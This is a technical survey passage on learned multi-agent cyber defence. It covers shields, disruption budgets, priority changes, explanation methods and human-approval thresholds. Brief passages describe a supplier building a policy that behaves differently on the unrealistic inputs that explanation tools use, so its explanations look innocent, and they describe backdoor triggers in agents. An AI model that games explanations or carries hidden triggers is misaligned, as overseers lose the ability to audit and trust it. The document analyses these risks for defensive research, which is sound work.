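Rules that only forbid actions can also reward inaction, since an agent that never restores either copy will never take both offline by restoring them. Anand and colleagues therefore also require that something good eventually happens, such as a robot reaching a charging station. Their shield can take on new rules while the robot is running, and a setting controls how strongly it pushes the robot towards the goal. "Eventually" is too weak for network defence, where an owner would probably want a deadline, such as removing every known intruder within an hour. The deadline may conflict with the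 rule about keeping copies online. The backward calculation can reveal this in advance, because it will mark the starting state as lost if no defence can satisfy both.

The owner could also write an exception that lets the agents disconnect both copies when they detect a wiper. But an intruder who knew about the exception could imitate a wiper to make the agents take the database offline. Requiring a person to confirm the exception would make that harder, but a real wiper could erase data during the delay.

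## Budgets for disruption and priorities that change during an incident

A shield can check a rule such as "never take both copies offline" one action at a time. Other protocols limit the total disruption over a period. For example, a company may accept any single rebuild or firewall change but not 300 of them in one shift. No single action breaks such a limit on its own, so the agents have to choose the actions that do the most good within it. Constrained reinforcement learning trains them to do this.

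### Turning a budget into a price

The method keeps the usual reward and adds a separate count for each kind of disruption. Silva, whose June 2026 study applies it to CAGE 4, writes the problem as

$$\max_\pi\ J_r(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_{c_k}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t c_t^k\Big] \le B_k \ \text{ for every } k$$

Here $c_t^k$ is the amount of disruption of type $k$ at step $t$, such as the number of Restores the team orders, and $B_k$ is the budget for a whole episode. The team should collect as much reward as it can while keeping the total disruption of each type, averaged over episodes, within its budget. The totals have no discount factor because a late Restore uses as much of the budget as an early one.

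Ordinary training has no way to handle such a condition, so the Lagrangian turns each budget into a price:

$$\mathcal{L}(\pi, \lambda) = J_r(\pi) - \sum_k \lambda_k \big(J_{c_k}(\pi) - B_k\big), \qquad \lambda_k \ge 0$$

The multiplier $\lambda_k$ is the number of points that training deducts for each unit of disruption. The policy first improves at the current prices. Each price then changes according to how far the last batch of episodes was from the budget:

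$$\lambda_k \leftarrow \max\big(0,\ \lambda_k + \eta\,(\hat{J}_{c_k} - B_k)\big)$$

where $\hat{J}_{c_k}$ is the batch's average total and $\eta$ is a step size, 0.01 in Silva's study. If a team averages 350 Restores against a budget of 50, the price of a Restore rises by 3 points. If it averages 20, the price falls by 0.3.

Suppose the multiplier for Restores in the database example has reached 3. During training, a Restore then loses 2 + 3 = 5 points, so it is better than waiting only when $10p > 5$, which raises the threshold from 0.2 to 0.5. False alerts that push both estimates to 0.25 no longer make the agents restore, so an attacker can't cause the 24-point outage that way. But an agent that estimates a 0.45 probability of intrusion also waits, even though waiting has an expected loss of 4.5 points and a Restore would lose the owner only 2. A higher threshold also lets the slow intruder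 do more before triggering a Restore.

The best policy often keeps this simple threshold form in larger problems. *Optimal Security Response to Network Intrusions in IT Systems* (2025) proves that, in its model of intrusion response, a threshold policy is a best response to any attacker strategy, whatever the multiplier. *Intrusion Tolerance for Networked Systems through Two-Level Feedback Control* (Hammar and Stadler, 2024) proves a similar result for deciding when to recover a machine and how many copies of a service to run. In an emulated network with ten types of intrusion, the paper's system improved availability and reduced operating costs compared with existing designs. A threshold also suits an owner who wants to inspect the policy, because the threshold is a single number.

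A fixed penalty for each Restore can't always make the agent restore at the rate the budget allows. Suppose the agent's estimate is 0.4 in every incident, and the owner allows an average of one Restore for every two incidents. The agent always restores if the penalty is below 2 and never restores if it is above 2. At exactly 2, both choices are equally good, so nothing in the reward leads the agent to restore half the time.

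Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021), in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, show that this difficulty affects a whole class of problems. They give the policy the current penalty for disruption as an input and keep updating that penalty after training ends. In the example, a Restore would raise the penalty above 2, so the agent would wait next time and the penalty would fall again. Their proof covers the long-run average, so it does not limit the disruption in any one incident.

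### What an average budget allows

Owners usually want a limit to hold in every incident, but an average can stay within budget when single incidents do not. In an example from *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026), the budget is 25. If 90 episodes out of 100 cause no disruption and the other ten cause 100 units each, the average is 10, yet one episode in ten reaches four times the budget.

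They then tested five standard algorithms on simulated robot navigation, in nine combinations of algorithm and task. The worst tenth of episodes used, on average, between 4.4 and 18.2 times the budget. Only one combination met the budget even when averaged over all episodes. Under stricter constraints, the robots stopped doing their task before their worst episodes came within the budget. Results were better on two locomotion tasks, where episodes were often both safe and productive. Network defence may be closer to the navigation tasks, because the worst intrusions also need the most rebuilding.

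The penalty weight accumulates past overruns, so the constrained quantity tends to swing above and below its budget, as *Constrained Flow Policy Updates* (2026) points out. If no policy can meet the budget, the weight keeps rising. In *Comfort as a Constraint or as a Cost in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a study of building temperature control, some episodes began outside the permitted range, and the weight reached its upper limit in all ten runs.

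A penalty only discourages an action, so a firm limit needs a mechanism that blocks it. *Learning When to Act* (2026) compared the two approaches on control tasks. A pendulum controller trained with a penalty still broke the rule at a rate of 8% in its best saved version and 43% in its final version. A component that overrode unsafe actions prevented all such violations by design.

A policy can also take its remaining allowance as an input, but *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026) notes that an established method of this kind still limits only the expected cost. In *Lagrangian or Lyapunov?*, Jeong, Ko and Hong (2026) combine learned penalties with a mask that blocks actions, for teams of agents that run a mobile phone network. Each base station has an energy budget that must hold on every run. The mask enforces the budget, and the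 penalties influence how the agents spread it over time.

### Three budgets in CAGE 4

Silva gives the CAGE 4 team three budgets per episode: 50 Restores, 10 Restores without supporting evidence and 20 firewall changes. A policy that stays within all three satisfies what Silva calls the safety contract. The numbers are test settings, and a company would choose its own to reflect its service agreements and staff capacity. The evidence test is lenient because a Restore counts as unsupported only if the agent observes no suspicious process or connection on any machine it guards. Rebuilding the wrong machine therefore counts as supported if the agent observes either on another machine it guards.

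The simpler of Silva's two constrained defenders, C-MAPPO-GAT, combines a shared critic, a graph network and a price for each budget. It also has a hard stop, which blocks any action that would draw on a budget the team has already used up. The fuller architecture, ACD³-GAT, adds several components:

- the remaining budgets as inputs to the policy
- extra weight on the worst training episodes
- a running estimate of how the attacker behaves
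- a screen that predicts how each candidate action would change the risk to nearby machines.

Silva ran each of the four learned defenders below three times, for 200 episodes each.

| Defender | Average score | Episodes over the Restore budget | Restores per episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared critic and graph network, no budgets | −3,979 | 100% | 355.4 |
| IPPO, no budgets | −4,254 | 100% | 314.4 |
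| Random actions | −5,149 | 100% | 426.1 |
| Does nothing | −6,792 | 0% | 0 |
| C-MAPPO-GAT | −6,992 | 0.3% | 15.5 |
| Restores on every malicious-process alert | −8,124 | 100% | 115.9 |
| ACD³-GAT | −8,144 | 13.8% | 48.2 |

Every learned defender without budgets, including several not shown here, exceeded the Restore budget in every episode. Adding budgets to the design in the first row cut overruns from 100% to 0.3% of episodes and Restores from 355.4 to 15.5 per episode.

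But the constrained team barely defended the network. It scored 3,013 points lower than the same design without budgets, and 200 points lower than a defender that does nothing, which also meets every budget. The fuller architecture did even worse. Silva argues that the loss is necessary because a team that always exceeds its budgets is not deployable. That is a good reason to reject the unconstrained teams, but not a reason to install the constrained one.

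C-MAPPO-GAT also left more than two thirds of its Restore budget unused. Slow updates to the penalty on Restores may be part of the reason. At 15.5 Restores per episode, the penalty falls by only about 0.35 per update, so a rise of 3 points takes about nine updates to undo. However, more training did not help. Two further runs of 300 episodes gave 10.1 Restores per episode and a score of −6,962.

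The study also doesn't show that good defence needs more than 50 Restores. The penalties that Rice and colleagues measured imply that H-MARL Expert, which scored about −131 in their tests, orders about 36 Restores per episode. It would meet the Restore budget on average without constrained training, though perhaps not in every episode. Silva's learners had much less training than most, with 200 episodes (100,000 steps) compared with the 2.5 million steps that Bates and colleagues gave each MiniCAGE agent. Silva uses published CAGE 4 scores only as reference points, because they lack the records of individual actions needed to check the budgets.

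The Restore counts may also overstate the disruption, because Silva counts actions by type when agents submit them, and CAGE 4 discards orders to busy agents. Rice and colleagues note that the simulator's record lists each discarded order as a Sleep, which does nothing. Comparing the counts with that record would show how many of the 355 rebuilds took place.

### Spending the budget, and running out

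The hard stop acts only once the budget is used up, so the team can still exceed it slightly. In a team that has ordered 49 Restores, all five agents can order another in the same step and bring the total to 54. This probably explains how ACD³-GAT averaged 48.2 Restores but exceeded 50 in 13.8% of episodes. If so, the overruns would be small, but the team would also be unable to restore anything for part of many episodes.

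An intruder could bring that moment forward with false alerts. Ordinary users in CAGE 4 already raise about 145 false alerts per episode, nearly three times the number of Restores in the budget.

A shared budget also requires a count of the actions all the agents have taken. Silva's training code adds up the actions of all five agents, but on a segmented network an agent may not know how much of the budget the others have used. The owner could instead give each agent ten Restores of its own, but an agent under heavy attack might then run out while the other four had plenty left.

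The headline violation rates cover only the Restore budget. In a separate test of 100 episodes, Silva had another component screen ACD³-GAT's actions by predicting whether they would lead to an overrun. The team exceeded the Restore budget in 5% of episodes but the firewall budget in 31%. It averaged 105 firewall changes per episode against a budget of 20, so the episodes that exceeded this budget must have averaged at least 290. The component's ranking rule may have contributed, because once a total has passed its budget, the rule marks every action as over budget, even doing nothing, and that check can no longer limit further changes.

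C-MAPPO-GAT stayed within its Restore budget in all 120 episodes on networks with unfamiliar layouts, averaging 14.9 Restores. Silva also trained an attacker for 20 rounds against each finished team. At its worst, C-MAPPO-GAT scored 476 points below its first-round result, while the same design without budgets fell by 1,147. The smaller drop may not mean that C-MAPPO-GAT is more robust, because it scored no better than an inactive team and so had less defence for an attacker to break. The attacker test also used only one trained team per method.

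Silva acknowledges that none of this is a formal guarantee. The theory behind the penalties applies to an idealised version of the problem, not to neural networks that see only part of the computer network. The update controls the average number of Restores, not the probability of exceeding 50. The measured rate of 0.3% comes from two overruns in 600 episodes, and a true rate of about 1% could also produce that result.

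### Changing priorities without retraining

A trained team has a fixed balance between security and disruption, but the owner's priorities may change during an incident. A hospital might put availability first until it learns that an intruder is copying patient records, and then care more about confidentiality.

One solution is to prepare a separate policy for each balance between defence and users' access to services. O'Driscoll, Hagen and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Automated Resilient Cyber Defence*, trained eleven policies on an enlarged CAGE 2 network, each weighting the two differently. Putting 40% of the weight on defence and 60% on access, rather than all of it on defence, roughly doubled the access score, from 2,360 to 4,817, but raised security losses from 687 to 1,159. In sample runs, switching policies halfway through an episode changed the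 defender's behaviour as intended.

Each policy took about four hours to train, and the number needed grows quickly with the number of objectives. A single network that takes the desired results as an input produced much the same results regardless of what was requested, perhaps because its training method cannot distinguish good actions from lucky outcomes.

Mujtaba, Ravichandran and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment of Autonomous Cyber Defense Agents via Adaptive Policy Shaping*, avoid training a policy for each priority. Their October 2026 study leaves the trained policy unchanged and mixes its action probabilities with those of a second policy:

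$$\pi_{\text{mixed}}(a) = (1 - \alpha)\,\pi_{\text{trained}}(a) + \alpha\,\pi_{\text{priority}}(a)$$

The second policy, $\pi_{\text{priority}}$, favours confidentiality, integrity or availability. It needs no training because a hand-written formula scores how much each action would help the chosen priority and makes higher-scoring actions more likely. If the trained policy would restore a server with probability 0.1 and the second policy with probability 0.7, combining them with $\alpha = 0.5$ gives a probability of 0.4.

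The adaptive version sets $\alpha$ at each step to 1 if the agent observes that an attack is affecting a server relevant to the priority, and to 0 otherwise, so the agent switches completely from one policy to the other. The switch comes one step after the attack, which leaves the server unprotected for that step.

The test used a modified CAGE 2 network with a database server, a front-end server and an authentication server. Confidentiality depends on the database and authentication servers, integrity on the front-end and authentication servers, and availability on all three. The ordinary reward did not account for these servers, so it gave the trained policy no incentive to protect them.

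The comparison method was reward shaping, which adds a bonus during training for actions that serve the priority and so requires a new agent for each priority. The experiments used networks of 16, 31, 46 and 61 machines, with new agents trained for each size. The table gives results for the smallest and largest networks. "Matching actions" is the share of steps on which the agent chose an action that served the priority. "Damage" is a weighted measure of successful attacks on the three servers. The unmodified policy's damage was 0.61 at both sizes.

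| Priority and network | Matching actions, reward shaping | Matching actions, adaptive | Damage, reward shaping | Damage, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidentiality, 16 machines | 90% | 52% | 0.27 | 0.28 |
| Confidentiality, 61 machines | 6% | 52% | 0.35 | 0.32 |
| Availability, 16 machines | 89% | 52% | 0.01 | 0.08 |
| Availability, 61 machines | 0% | 52% | 0.61 | 0.08 |

Mujtaba and colleagues conclude that reward shaping collapses on large networks, which is clearly true for availability but less clear for confidentiality. For confidentiality, the share of matching actions fell to 6%, but the servers suffered only slightly more damage than under the adaptive method. The share of matching actions is therefore a poor substitute for measuring damage to the servers.

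The adaptive rule also did little better than a constant mixture. On the smallest network, with confidentiality as the priority, it scored −970 on the ordinary reward, compared with −991 for a constant $\alpha$ of 0.5 and −588 for the unmodified policy. The rule was more useful against an attacker that left the three servers alone. It then scored −731, almost the same as the unmodified policy's −729, while the constant mixture scored −804.

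Protecting availability on the largest network greatly reduced the ordinary reward. The adaptive agent scored −17,074, compared with −2,358 for the unmodified policy and −9,248 for a defender that only monitors. Penalties for Restores can account for at most 500 points of this loss. The attacker, kept away from the three servers, probably spent more time on the machines that the reward does count. An owner who changes the priority therefore also needs to know what the agent will stop protecting.

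Changing the mixture can also push disruption over a budget that the policy learned through penalties, because the second policy may restore machines far more often. A hard limit enforced outside both policies would still apply, but neither Silva nor Mujtaba and colleagues tested the two methods together.

Mujtaba and colleagues tested a single defender, but a team would also have to coordinate when its agents switch policies. If each database agent switched to a policy that favours integrity as soon as its own copy came under attack, an intruder who attacked both copies could make both agents restore at the same time and take the database offline.

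## Explaining what a learned team did and why

Suppose that this attack succeeds and the database goes offline. Several people will ask why, and they need different answers.

| Who asks | Question | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Analyst, during the incident | Should I stop this action? | The evidence behind the action and the likely result of waiting |
| Investigator, afterwards | What happened, in what order, and what led to it? | A replay of what each agent observed and did |
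| Engineer testing the policy | Does it rely on the right inputs, and where does it fail? | Tests that change one input or one agent at a time |
| Authority approving its use | How will the agents behave in situations nobody has tested? | Rules that a person can read, and a list of known failures |

*Can We Trust Autonomous Cyber Defence for Military Systems?* (Revell, 2023) summarises several explanation projects from the UK's ARCD programme. In one project, on teams of learned defenders, the researchers concluded that a step-by-step view and a post-mortem view need separate designs. They also advised evaluators to judge an explanation separately from the agent's performance. An accurate explanation of a bad decision is useful, but a user who has just watched the agent fail may give it a low mark.

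### Scoring the inputs

One kind of explanation gives each input a score for its part in a decision. The simplest way to get a score is to remove the input and measure how much the policy's output changes. Suppose a learned database agent receives two kinds of alert, one for suspicious logins and one for suspicious processes:

| Alerts present | Probability of restoring |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.05 |
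| Login alert only | 0.15 |
| Process alert only | 0.25 |
| Both | 0.85 |

The agent receives both alerts and restores. Removing the login alert would lower the probability of restoring by 0.60, and removing the process alert would lower it by 0.70. These reductions add up to 1.30, but the two alerts together raised the probability by only 0.80. The sum is larger because it counts the part of the increase that requires both alerts twice.

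Shapley values, which come from game theory, avoid this by averaging over every order in which the inputs could arrive:

$$\phi_j = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{j\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big(f(S \cup \{j\}) - f(S)\big)$$

Here $N$ is the set of all $n$ inputs, and $f(S)$ is the policy's output when only the inputs in $S$ are present. The login alert adds 0.10 if it comes first and 0.60 if it comes second, so its value is the average, 0.35. The process alert adds 0.20 if it comes first and 0.70 if it comes second, so its value is 0.45. The two values now add up to 0.80. A CAGE 4 agent has 210 inputs, which can be combined in $2^{210}$ ways, so SHAP, the usual software for computing these values, has to approximate them.

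The login alert alone raises the probability by only 0.10, so its score of 0.35 is easy to misread as the effect it would have by itself. The scores would be the same if an attacker had faked both alerts. *Forensic-Oriented Intrusion Detection Using Synthetic Network Traffic Data and Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that SHAP values measure a statistical relationship between inputs and a model's output, and that investigators cannot use them alone to prove that a suspect meant harm.

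*Evaluating explainable AI for deep learning-based network intrusion detection system alert classification* (2025) describes two alternatives. LIME makes many slightly altered copies of an input, records the model's output for each, and fits a simple formula to the results. Integrated gradients moves the input gradually from a baseline to its actual value and adds up the model's sensitivity to it along the way. At the halfway point, this method gives a yes-or-no alert the value 0.5, which never occurs on a network.

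### Other ways to explain a policy

| Method | What it needs | What it produces | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical moments | A simulator | The steps that decided the result | It shows when a choice mattered, but not why the agent made it |
| Diagrams and summaries | Records of many episodes | Typical sequences of actions and results | Rare behaviour disappears in the summary |
| Counterfactual | A policy that can be run again | A change that would have led to a different action | The change may be impossible on a real network |
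| Decision-tree copy | Many recorded observations and actions | Readable rules that imitate the policy | The copy may differ from the policy in rare cases |
| Readable policy | A design chosen before training | The actual rules | The policy may perform worse |

Knowing which steps were critical would help an investigator who faces a 500-step log. *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Cheng, Yu and Xing, 2025) describes StateMask, which trains a second network to replace the agent's actions with random ones wherever this hardly affects the final reward. The critical steps are those where the network keeps the agent's own action.

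A counterfactual is useful to the analyst because it identifies something they can check. In the earlier false-alert example, one alert raised the agent's estimate from 0.1 to 0.25. The counterfactual is that the agent would have waited without this alert, so the analyst knows which alert to verify. Counterfactuals about a whole incident are harder to establish, because a different action at step 40 changes what follows and nobody can rerun a real intrusion.

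An engineer can copy a policy into a decision tree by recording what the policy does in many situations and fitting a tree of yes-or-no questions to the records. If the tree matches the policy on 98% of steps, it would differ on about ten steps in a 500-step episode. These could easily be the steps during an intrusion, which are rare in the records. An authority that approved the system after reading the tree would then have approved a different policy from the one that runs. If the tree defends well enough, the owner could install it in place of the original policy.

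Many designs are only partly readable. H-MARL Expert has a one-line rule at the top and neural networks below it. In Zhang and colleagues' C-MADF, a person can read which investigation steps the system permits, but learned policies choose among them. The interface therefore shows a reviewer which actions each policy prefers, the evidence for and against them, how far the policies disagree, and the projected cost and benefit.

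A readable model can still be inaccurate. Another ARCD project in Revell's summary built a model that combines a neural network with logical rules, which users could query one by one. The model was poor at classifying malicious insiders, partly because their behaviour overlapped with that of honest staff.

### What explanations revealed about CAGE 2 defenders

*DeepXplain* (2026) notes that explainable reinforcement learning has rarely been used in cyber defence. Two studies of CAGE 2 defenders give examples of what it can find.

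Foley, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Inroads into Autonomous Network Defence using Explained Reinforcement Learning*, began by recording each attacker's first four actions and their results, which they drew as a diagram of states and transitions. The diagrams for B-line and Meander differed clearly, so the researchers used the difference to write a rule that identifies an attacker as Meander if it scans two different machines within four steps. The rule identified both attackers correctly every time across 1,000 test episodes. An earlier learned selector had recognised B-line 76.8% of the time and had never recognised Meander.

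The diagram led to a better defender, but it described only those two scripts. A Meander that scanned just one machine in its first four steps would count as B-line, the same mistake CardiffUni's selector made.

Foley and colleagues then removed one kind of information at a time from their trained defenders' inputs. The defender trained against Meander normally scored about −18. It scored −45 without information about past scans and −781 without information about which machines the attacker had access to. SHAP also ranked the access information as most important and the scan information second. Foley and colleagues conclude that the agents are aware that they need to remove attackers from machines, but the result shows only that the defender depends on the access information. A defender that used this information badly would depend on it too.

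In *Interpreting Agent Behaviors in Reinforcement-Learning-Based Cyber-Battle Simulation Platforms*, Claypoole, Cheung and colleagues (2025) looked at what defenders do with such information. For CardiffUni and the third-placed entry, Mindrake, they tracked the true state of every machine before and after each action over 9,000 episodes. Both defenders usually cleared an intruder within one or two steps of a break-in. But 65–70% of their Restores were on machines where the intruder had only ordinary user access. Remove would have worked there too, without the penalty or disruption.

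An engineer who looked only at the input scores would probably have been reassured, because the policies relied on sensible information. The count of Restores shows a fault that the scores do not, but not what caused it. The agents' information about access may have been unreliable, or the one-point penalty may have been too small for them to learn the difference.

About 56% of CardiffUni's actions were Removes, and fewer than 1% of these targeted a machine where Remove could work. Claypoole and colleagues call this devastating for CardiffUni, which seems too strong, since Remove carried no penalty in CAGE 2 and CardiffUni won. Their step-by-step diagrams suggest that Remove was the agent's default when it had no break-in to respond to. In a company where an analyst reviews each Remove, this would waste much of the analyst's time.

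When no other action was needed, Mindrake set up decoys instead. Decoys blocked up to 94% of the attempts that would have directly given an attacker administrator access.

Both studies took a lot of custom analysis. *CybORGView* (Tholl, El Mezouar and Al Mallah, 2026) describes a web tool that makes some of this analysis routine. The tool shows the network as the defender perceives it beside the network's true state, step by step, so an engineer can tell a bad decision from a reasonable one based on bad information. It does not yet support teams, and outside a simulator an investigator would have to reconstruct the true state from evidence.

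### Explaining how an attacker learns

In *Unveiling the Black Box*, Goel, Moore and colleagues (2025) explained a learning attacker in Microsoft's CyberBattleSim simulator, on networks of 12 to 500 machines. The strategy layer of their framework compares attackers that explore a lot at the start with those that exploit early, and separates the period before half the network is compromised from the period after. The other layer tracks the value the attacker assigns to each action during training, and the experiences that changed those values most.

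The attacker came to prefer cracking a password store on the networks of 22 and 100 machines, and probing Windows machines on the largest network. Goel and colleagues infer that reconnaissance is worth more on large networks. But the attacker had only 40 training episodes in this test, compared with 200 on the same network in another of their tests, so it may still have been exploring its options.

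The framework could help an engineer notice that an agent has learned a bad habit in training. It is less useful to an analyst because, as Goel and colleagues acknowledge, a defender cannot observe the internal values of a real attacker's program. They say the method also applies to defenders, but they tested it on only one attacker and with no users. An ARCD project came closer to what an analyst needs, with a network that predicts an attacker's target from the attacker's behaviour. It predicted the targeted user more easily than the exact machine.

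### When the reason lies with a teammate

All these methods explain one policy at a time. In the database example, the agents settled on fixed roles in which A restores first and B waits, even when both estimate a 0.4 probability of an intruder. An analyst who asks why B waited will get scores for B's inputs, all of which concern copy B. These scores cannot explain the wait, because an agent on its own should restore at 0.4. B waits because A nearly always restored during training, which shaped B's weights. The analyst might wrongly conclude that the alerts on copy B were too weak.

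A better explanation compares joint actions. While A is restoring, a second Restore would take the database offline.

Some researchers instead use Shapley values to divide a team's result among its agents. In the example, the average penalty is 8 if nobody restores, 6 if either agent does and 24 if both do. Restoring first lowers the penalty by 2, and restoring second raises it by 18. If both restore, each agent's share is the average of these two effects, an increase of 8. The shares correctly add up to the total increase of 16, but they make both Restores look harmful, when either one alone would have helped.

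Separate summaries of each agent can mislead too. Suppose that over many incidents A alone restores in 40%, B alone in 30% and neither in 30%. A waits in 60% of incidents and B in 70%, so each summary would give waiting as the usual behaviour. A reader would think the team normally does nothing, when one agent or the other restores in 70% of incidents.

Boggess, Kraus and Feng (2025), in *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies*, developed a joint summary for teams whose members act on their own local observations. Their earlier *Toward Policy Explanations for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) and *Explainable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Temporal Queries* (2023) had covered teams under central control. The new method builds a diagram from the record of one episode:

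1. List the tasks that each agent completed, in order.
2. Draw one node per task and label it with every agent that took part.
3. Draw an arrow from each task to the same agent's next task.
4. Delete any arrow that a longer path already implies.

If no path connects two tasks, the record does not specify their order. The method also answers questions about when agents do a task, why they did not do it, and what they do next. For a "when" question, it collects the cases in which the agents did the task and finds the shortest logical condition that separates those cases from the rest. The answer uses "may" for conditions whose order is unclear. For example, an answer might be that task A must be complete before agents 2 and 4 can do task C, and that task B may also need to be complete.

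For the database, the answer to "Why didn't B restore?" might be that A may need to finish its own Restore first. This answer identifies the teammate involved, which B's input scores could not do, but it still only describes a pattern in the records. To check whether A's behaviour is the cause, an engineer could keep A idle in the simulator and see whether B restores. If B still waits, it has learned to wait regardless of what A does.

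Boggess and colleagues tested the diagrams with 20 people, who answered questions about simulated rescue robots. Participants got an average of 4.25 of 6 questions right with the diagrams, compared with 3.1 when they saw a separate graph for each robot. In a second study, 21 people also made significantly more correct predictions using the answers to "when", "why not" and "what" questions than using answers merged from separate accounts of each robot.

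The method was not tested on cyber defence, and it has limits that would matter on a network. In one setting, 100 episodes produced 100 different diagrams. For four warehouse robots with 19 tasks, the answer to a "when" question contained 153 conditions, all marked "may", which would not be useful. Network logs usually have timestamps, so an investigator would often know the order of events and could avoid some of this uncertainty.

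The diagrams also leave out messages. Input scores could show that a 1 from A made B less likely to restore, but not what the 1 meant. Contractor decoded DIAL's one-bit messages by hand. For longer messages, an engineer could list what the sender had observed each time it sent a particular message, which would suggest what it meant. The engineer could then change the message in the simulator and record how the receiver's action changes, to test whether the receiver acts on it.

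### Plausible explanations that are wrong

Faithfulness is how far an explanation reports what actually determined a decision, and people judge it poorly. In the first study by Boggess and colleagues, participants answered questions much more accurately with the joint diagrams than with the separate graphs. Yet they rated the joint diagrams higher on only one of seven qualities, completeness, and found the separate graphs about as understandable and trustworthy.

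Input scores can be unfaithful because of how the software computes them. *Protocol-Aware Auditing of Domain-Blind Feature Attribution in Network Intrusion Detection* (El-Mahmoud, Rivas and colleagues, 2026) points out that the usual methods test a model on altered records that could never occur. An altered record might have a largest packet smaller than its average packet, or TCP flags on a connection that doesn't use TCP. The model's response to such records is irrelevant to real traffic, but it still affects the explanation.

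The researchers prove that if a method tests only valid records, two models that agree on all valid records get the same explanation. If the method also tests impossible records, the explanations can differ. Earlier work they cite showed that a model can detect these impossible records and behave differently on them. A dishonest supplier could therefore sell a policy whose explanations look innocent.

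El-Mahmoud and colleagues compared standard LIME with a version that uses only valid records, on four public datasets and three types of traffic classifier. In six of the twelve combinations, standard LIME picked the same top inputs on every run. The restricted version's picks overlapped by only 0.575 on average, where 1 means identical. Consistency is therefore not good evidence that an explanation is right.

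They also measured how well the scores correlated with the effect of replacing top-ranked inputs with average values. Restricting LIME reversed the sign of this correlation in five of the twelve cases. For neural networks, the average correlation fell from 0.28 to −0.07. Replacing inputs with averages can create impossible records, as LIME can, so these results don't show that the restriction made LIME less faithful.

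Explanation methods also disagree with each other. On one dataset, LIME and SHAP rankings of the inputs to the same type of neural network had a correlation of −0.14. Using only valid records raised agreement across methods and models from 0.22 to 0.37, which is still weak. These experiments used classifiers, not agents that act over many steps.

An engineer with a simulator can test an explanation directly. Cheng and colleagues describe the usual check, in which removing the inputs or steps that the explanation marks as critical should sharply reduce performance, while removing others should hardly affect it. Because removing an input can create an impossible observation, the engineer could instead replace it with a value from another real episode that fits the remaining inputs. Asking people to predict the agent's next action is also a good test, and more useful than asking whether they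 like the explanation.

Summaries of behaviour avoid part of the problem because they report events. But they are only as accurate as the log, and a log of orders may include Restores that never ran.

### What explanations give away

The attribution in the worked example would be valuable to an intruder, who would learn from it that avoiding the process alert lowers the probability of a Restore from 0.85 to 0.15. An intruder who wanted to cause an outage would also learn that faking both alerts raises that probability from 0.05 to 0.85.

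Cheng and colleagues describe attacks that use explanations against an agent in games and other simulated tasks. The attacker collects episodes in which the agent wins, uses an explanation method to find the decisive steps, and interferes only there. Interfering at 10% of steps lowered the reward substantially. More faithful explanations produced stronger attacks, so improving explanations for the owner also makes them more dangerous if they leak. In another experiment, attackers used input scores to decide how to alter one agent's observations, and the whole team did much worse.

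Explanations can also leak the data used to train a policy. For a network defender, that data might describe the owner's machines and traffic. An ARCD project studied attackers who use explanations to reconstruct training data. Its best countermeasure disguised the inputs and added meaningless ones. This increased the reconstruction error by about 33% on average but did not prevent attackers from stealing data.

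Keeping explanations secret offers only partial protection, because an attacker who has stolen a copy of the policy can compute them from it. Withholding explanations would then hinder only the owner's staff.

Defenders can use the same information to repair a policy. If the scores show that every Restore depends almost entirely on one alert, an engineer can retrain the agent on episodes where that alert is missing or false. Explanations may also expose a backdoor. SHINE, a method from Cheng and colleagues, searches recorded episodes for moments when a hidden trigger was probably active, isolates the inputs those moments have in common, and retrains the agent to ignore them. It can only find triggers that appear in the records, so it would probably miss a backdoor that the attacker has not yet used.

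*Enhancing Adversarial Robustness of IoT Intrusion Detection via SHAP-Based Attribution Fingerprinting* (2025) uses explanations to detect attacks. A second model learns to distinguish manipulated traffic from clean traffic by the pattern of its SHAP values. An attacker who knows about this model could try to imitate the clean pattern as well. El-Mahmoud and colleagues did not test attackers who target the explanation, but even ordinary attacks on the classifiers changed the explanations considerably. With the most stable method, the similarity between explanations before and after an attack averaged 0.45, where 1 means that the relative scores stayed the same. Some of that change is legitimate, because the attacks often changed the classifier's answer too, but an analyst who reads an explanation during an attack cannot easily tell which changes are legitimate.

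## Which actions wait for human approval

An analyst deciding whether to approve a Restore must judge such explanations while an intruder may already be on the machine. The network's owner therefore has to decide in advance which actions are worth delaying for approval, and what the agents should do if nobody answers.

### Four arrangements

People use the standard terms human "in", "on" and "out of" the loop inconsistently. *Chapter 3* of a survey by the security company Darktrace uses "in the loop" for AI that acts only with approval. Heaton (2026), in *NCSC has written the rules for AI that acts on its own*, summarises the NCSC's scheme in an order that makes approval of each step "on the loop". Describing what happens under each arrangement when nobody responds makes the differences clearer.

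| Arrangement | If nobody responds | What people need | Time they have |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person approves each action | Nothing happens | The evidence for the action and its likely side effects | As long as the owner can let an intrusion run |
| A person can veto or stop actions | The action goes ahead | Notice of the action, a live view and a working stop control | The notice period |
| Agents act freely within set limits | The action goes ahead | Test results beforehand and logs afterwards | None during the incident |
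| Approval depends on reversibility and confidence | The owner's rule for that action applies | A list of actions that agents can undo, and reliable probability estimates | As for approval, but for fewer actions |

In Darktrace's survey, 70% of security professionals said that AI in their security operations centre acts only with human approval, and 14% said it can take some actions without approval. 74% said they were limiting the AI's autonomy until its explanations improved, but 89% said they already had good visibility into its reasoning.

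### What waiting costs

Suppose the team loses 1 point for each minute an intruder is on one database copy, up to 10 points, and a Restore still deducts 2. A reviewer takes 4 minutes and is always right. If there is an intruder and the team asks first, it loses 4 points from the damage and 2 from the Restore. If the copy is clean, the reviewer refuses the Restore and the team loses nothing. The team therefore loses $6p$ points on average if it asks and 2 if it restores at once, so asking is better when $p$ is below one third.

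More generally, let $R$ be the price of the action, $d$ the damage per minute and $T$ the review time. Asking is better than acting at once when

$$p\,(R + dT) < R, \quad \text{or} \quad p < \frac{R}{R + dT}$$

| Case | $R$ | $d$ | $T$ | Ask first if $p$ is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The example | 2 | 1 | 4 | 0.33 |
| Faster reviewer | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.67 |
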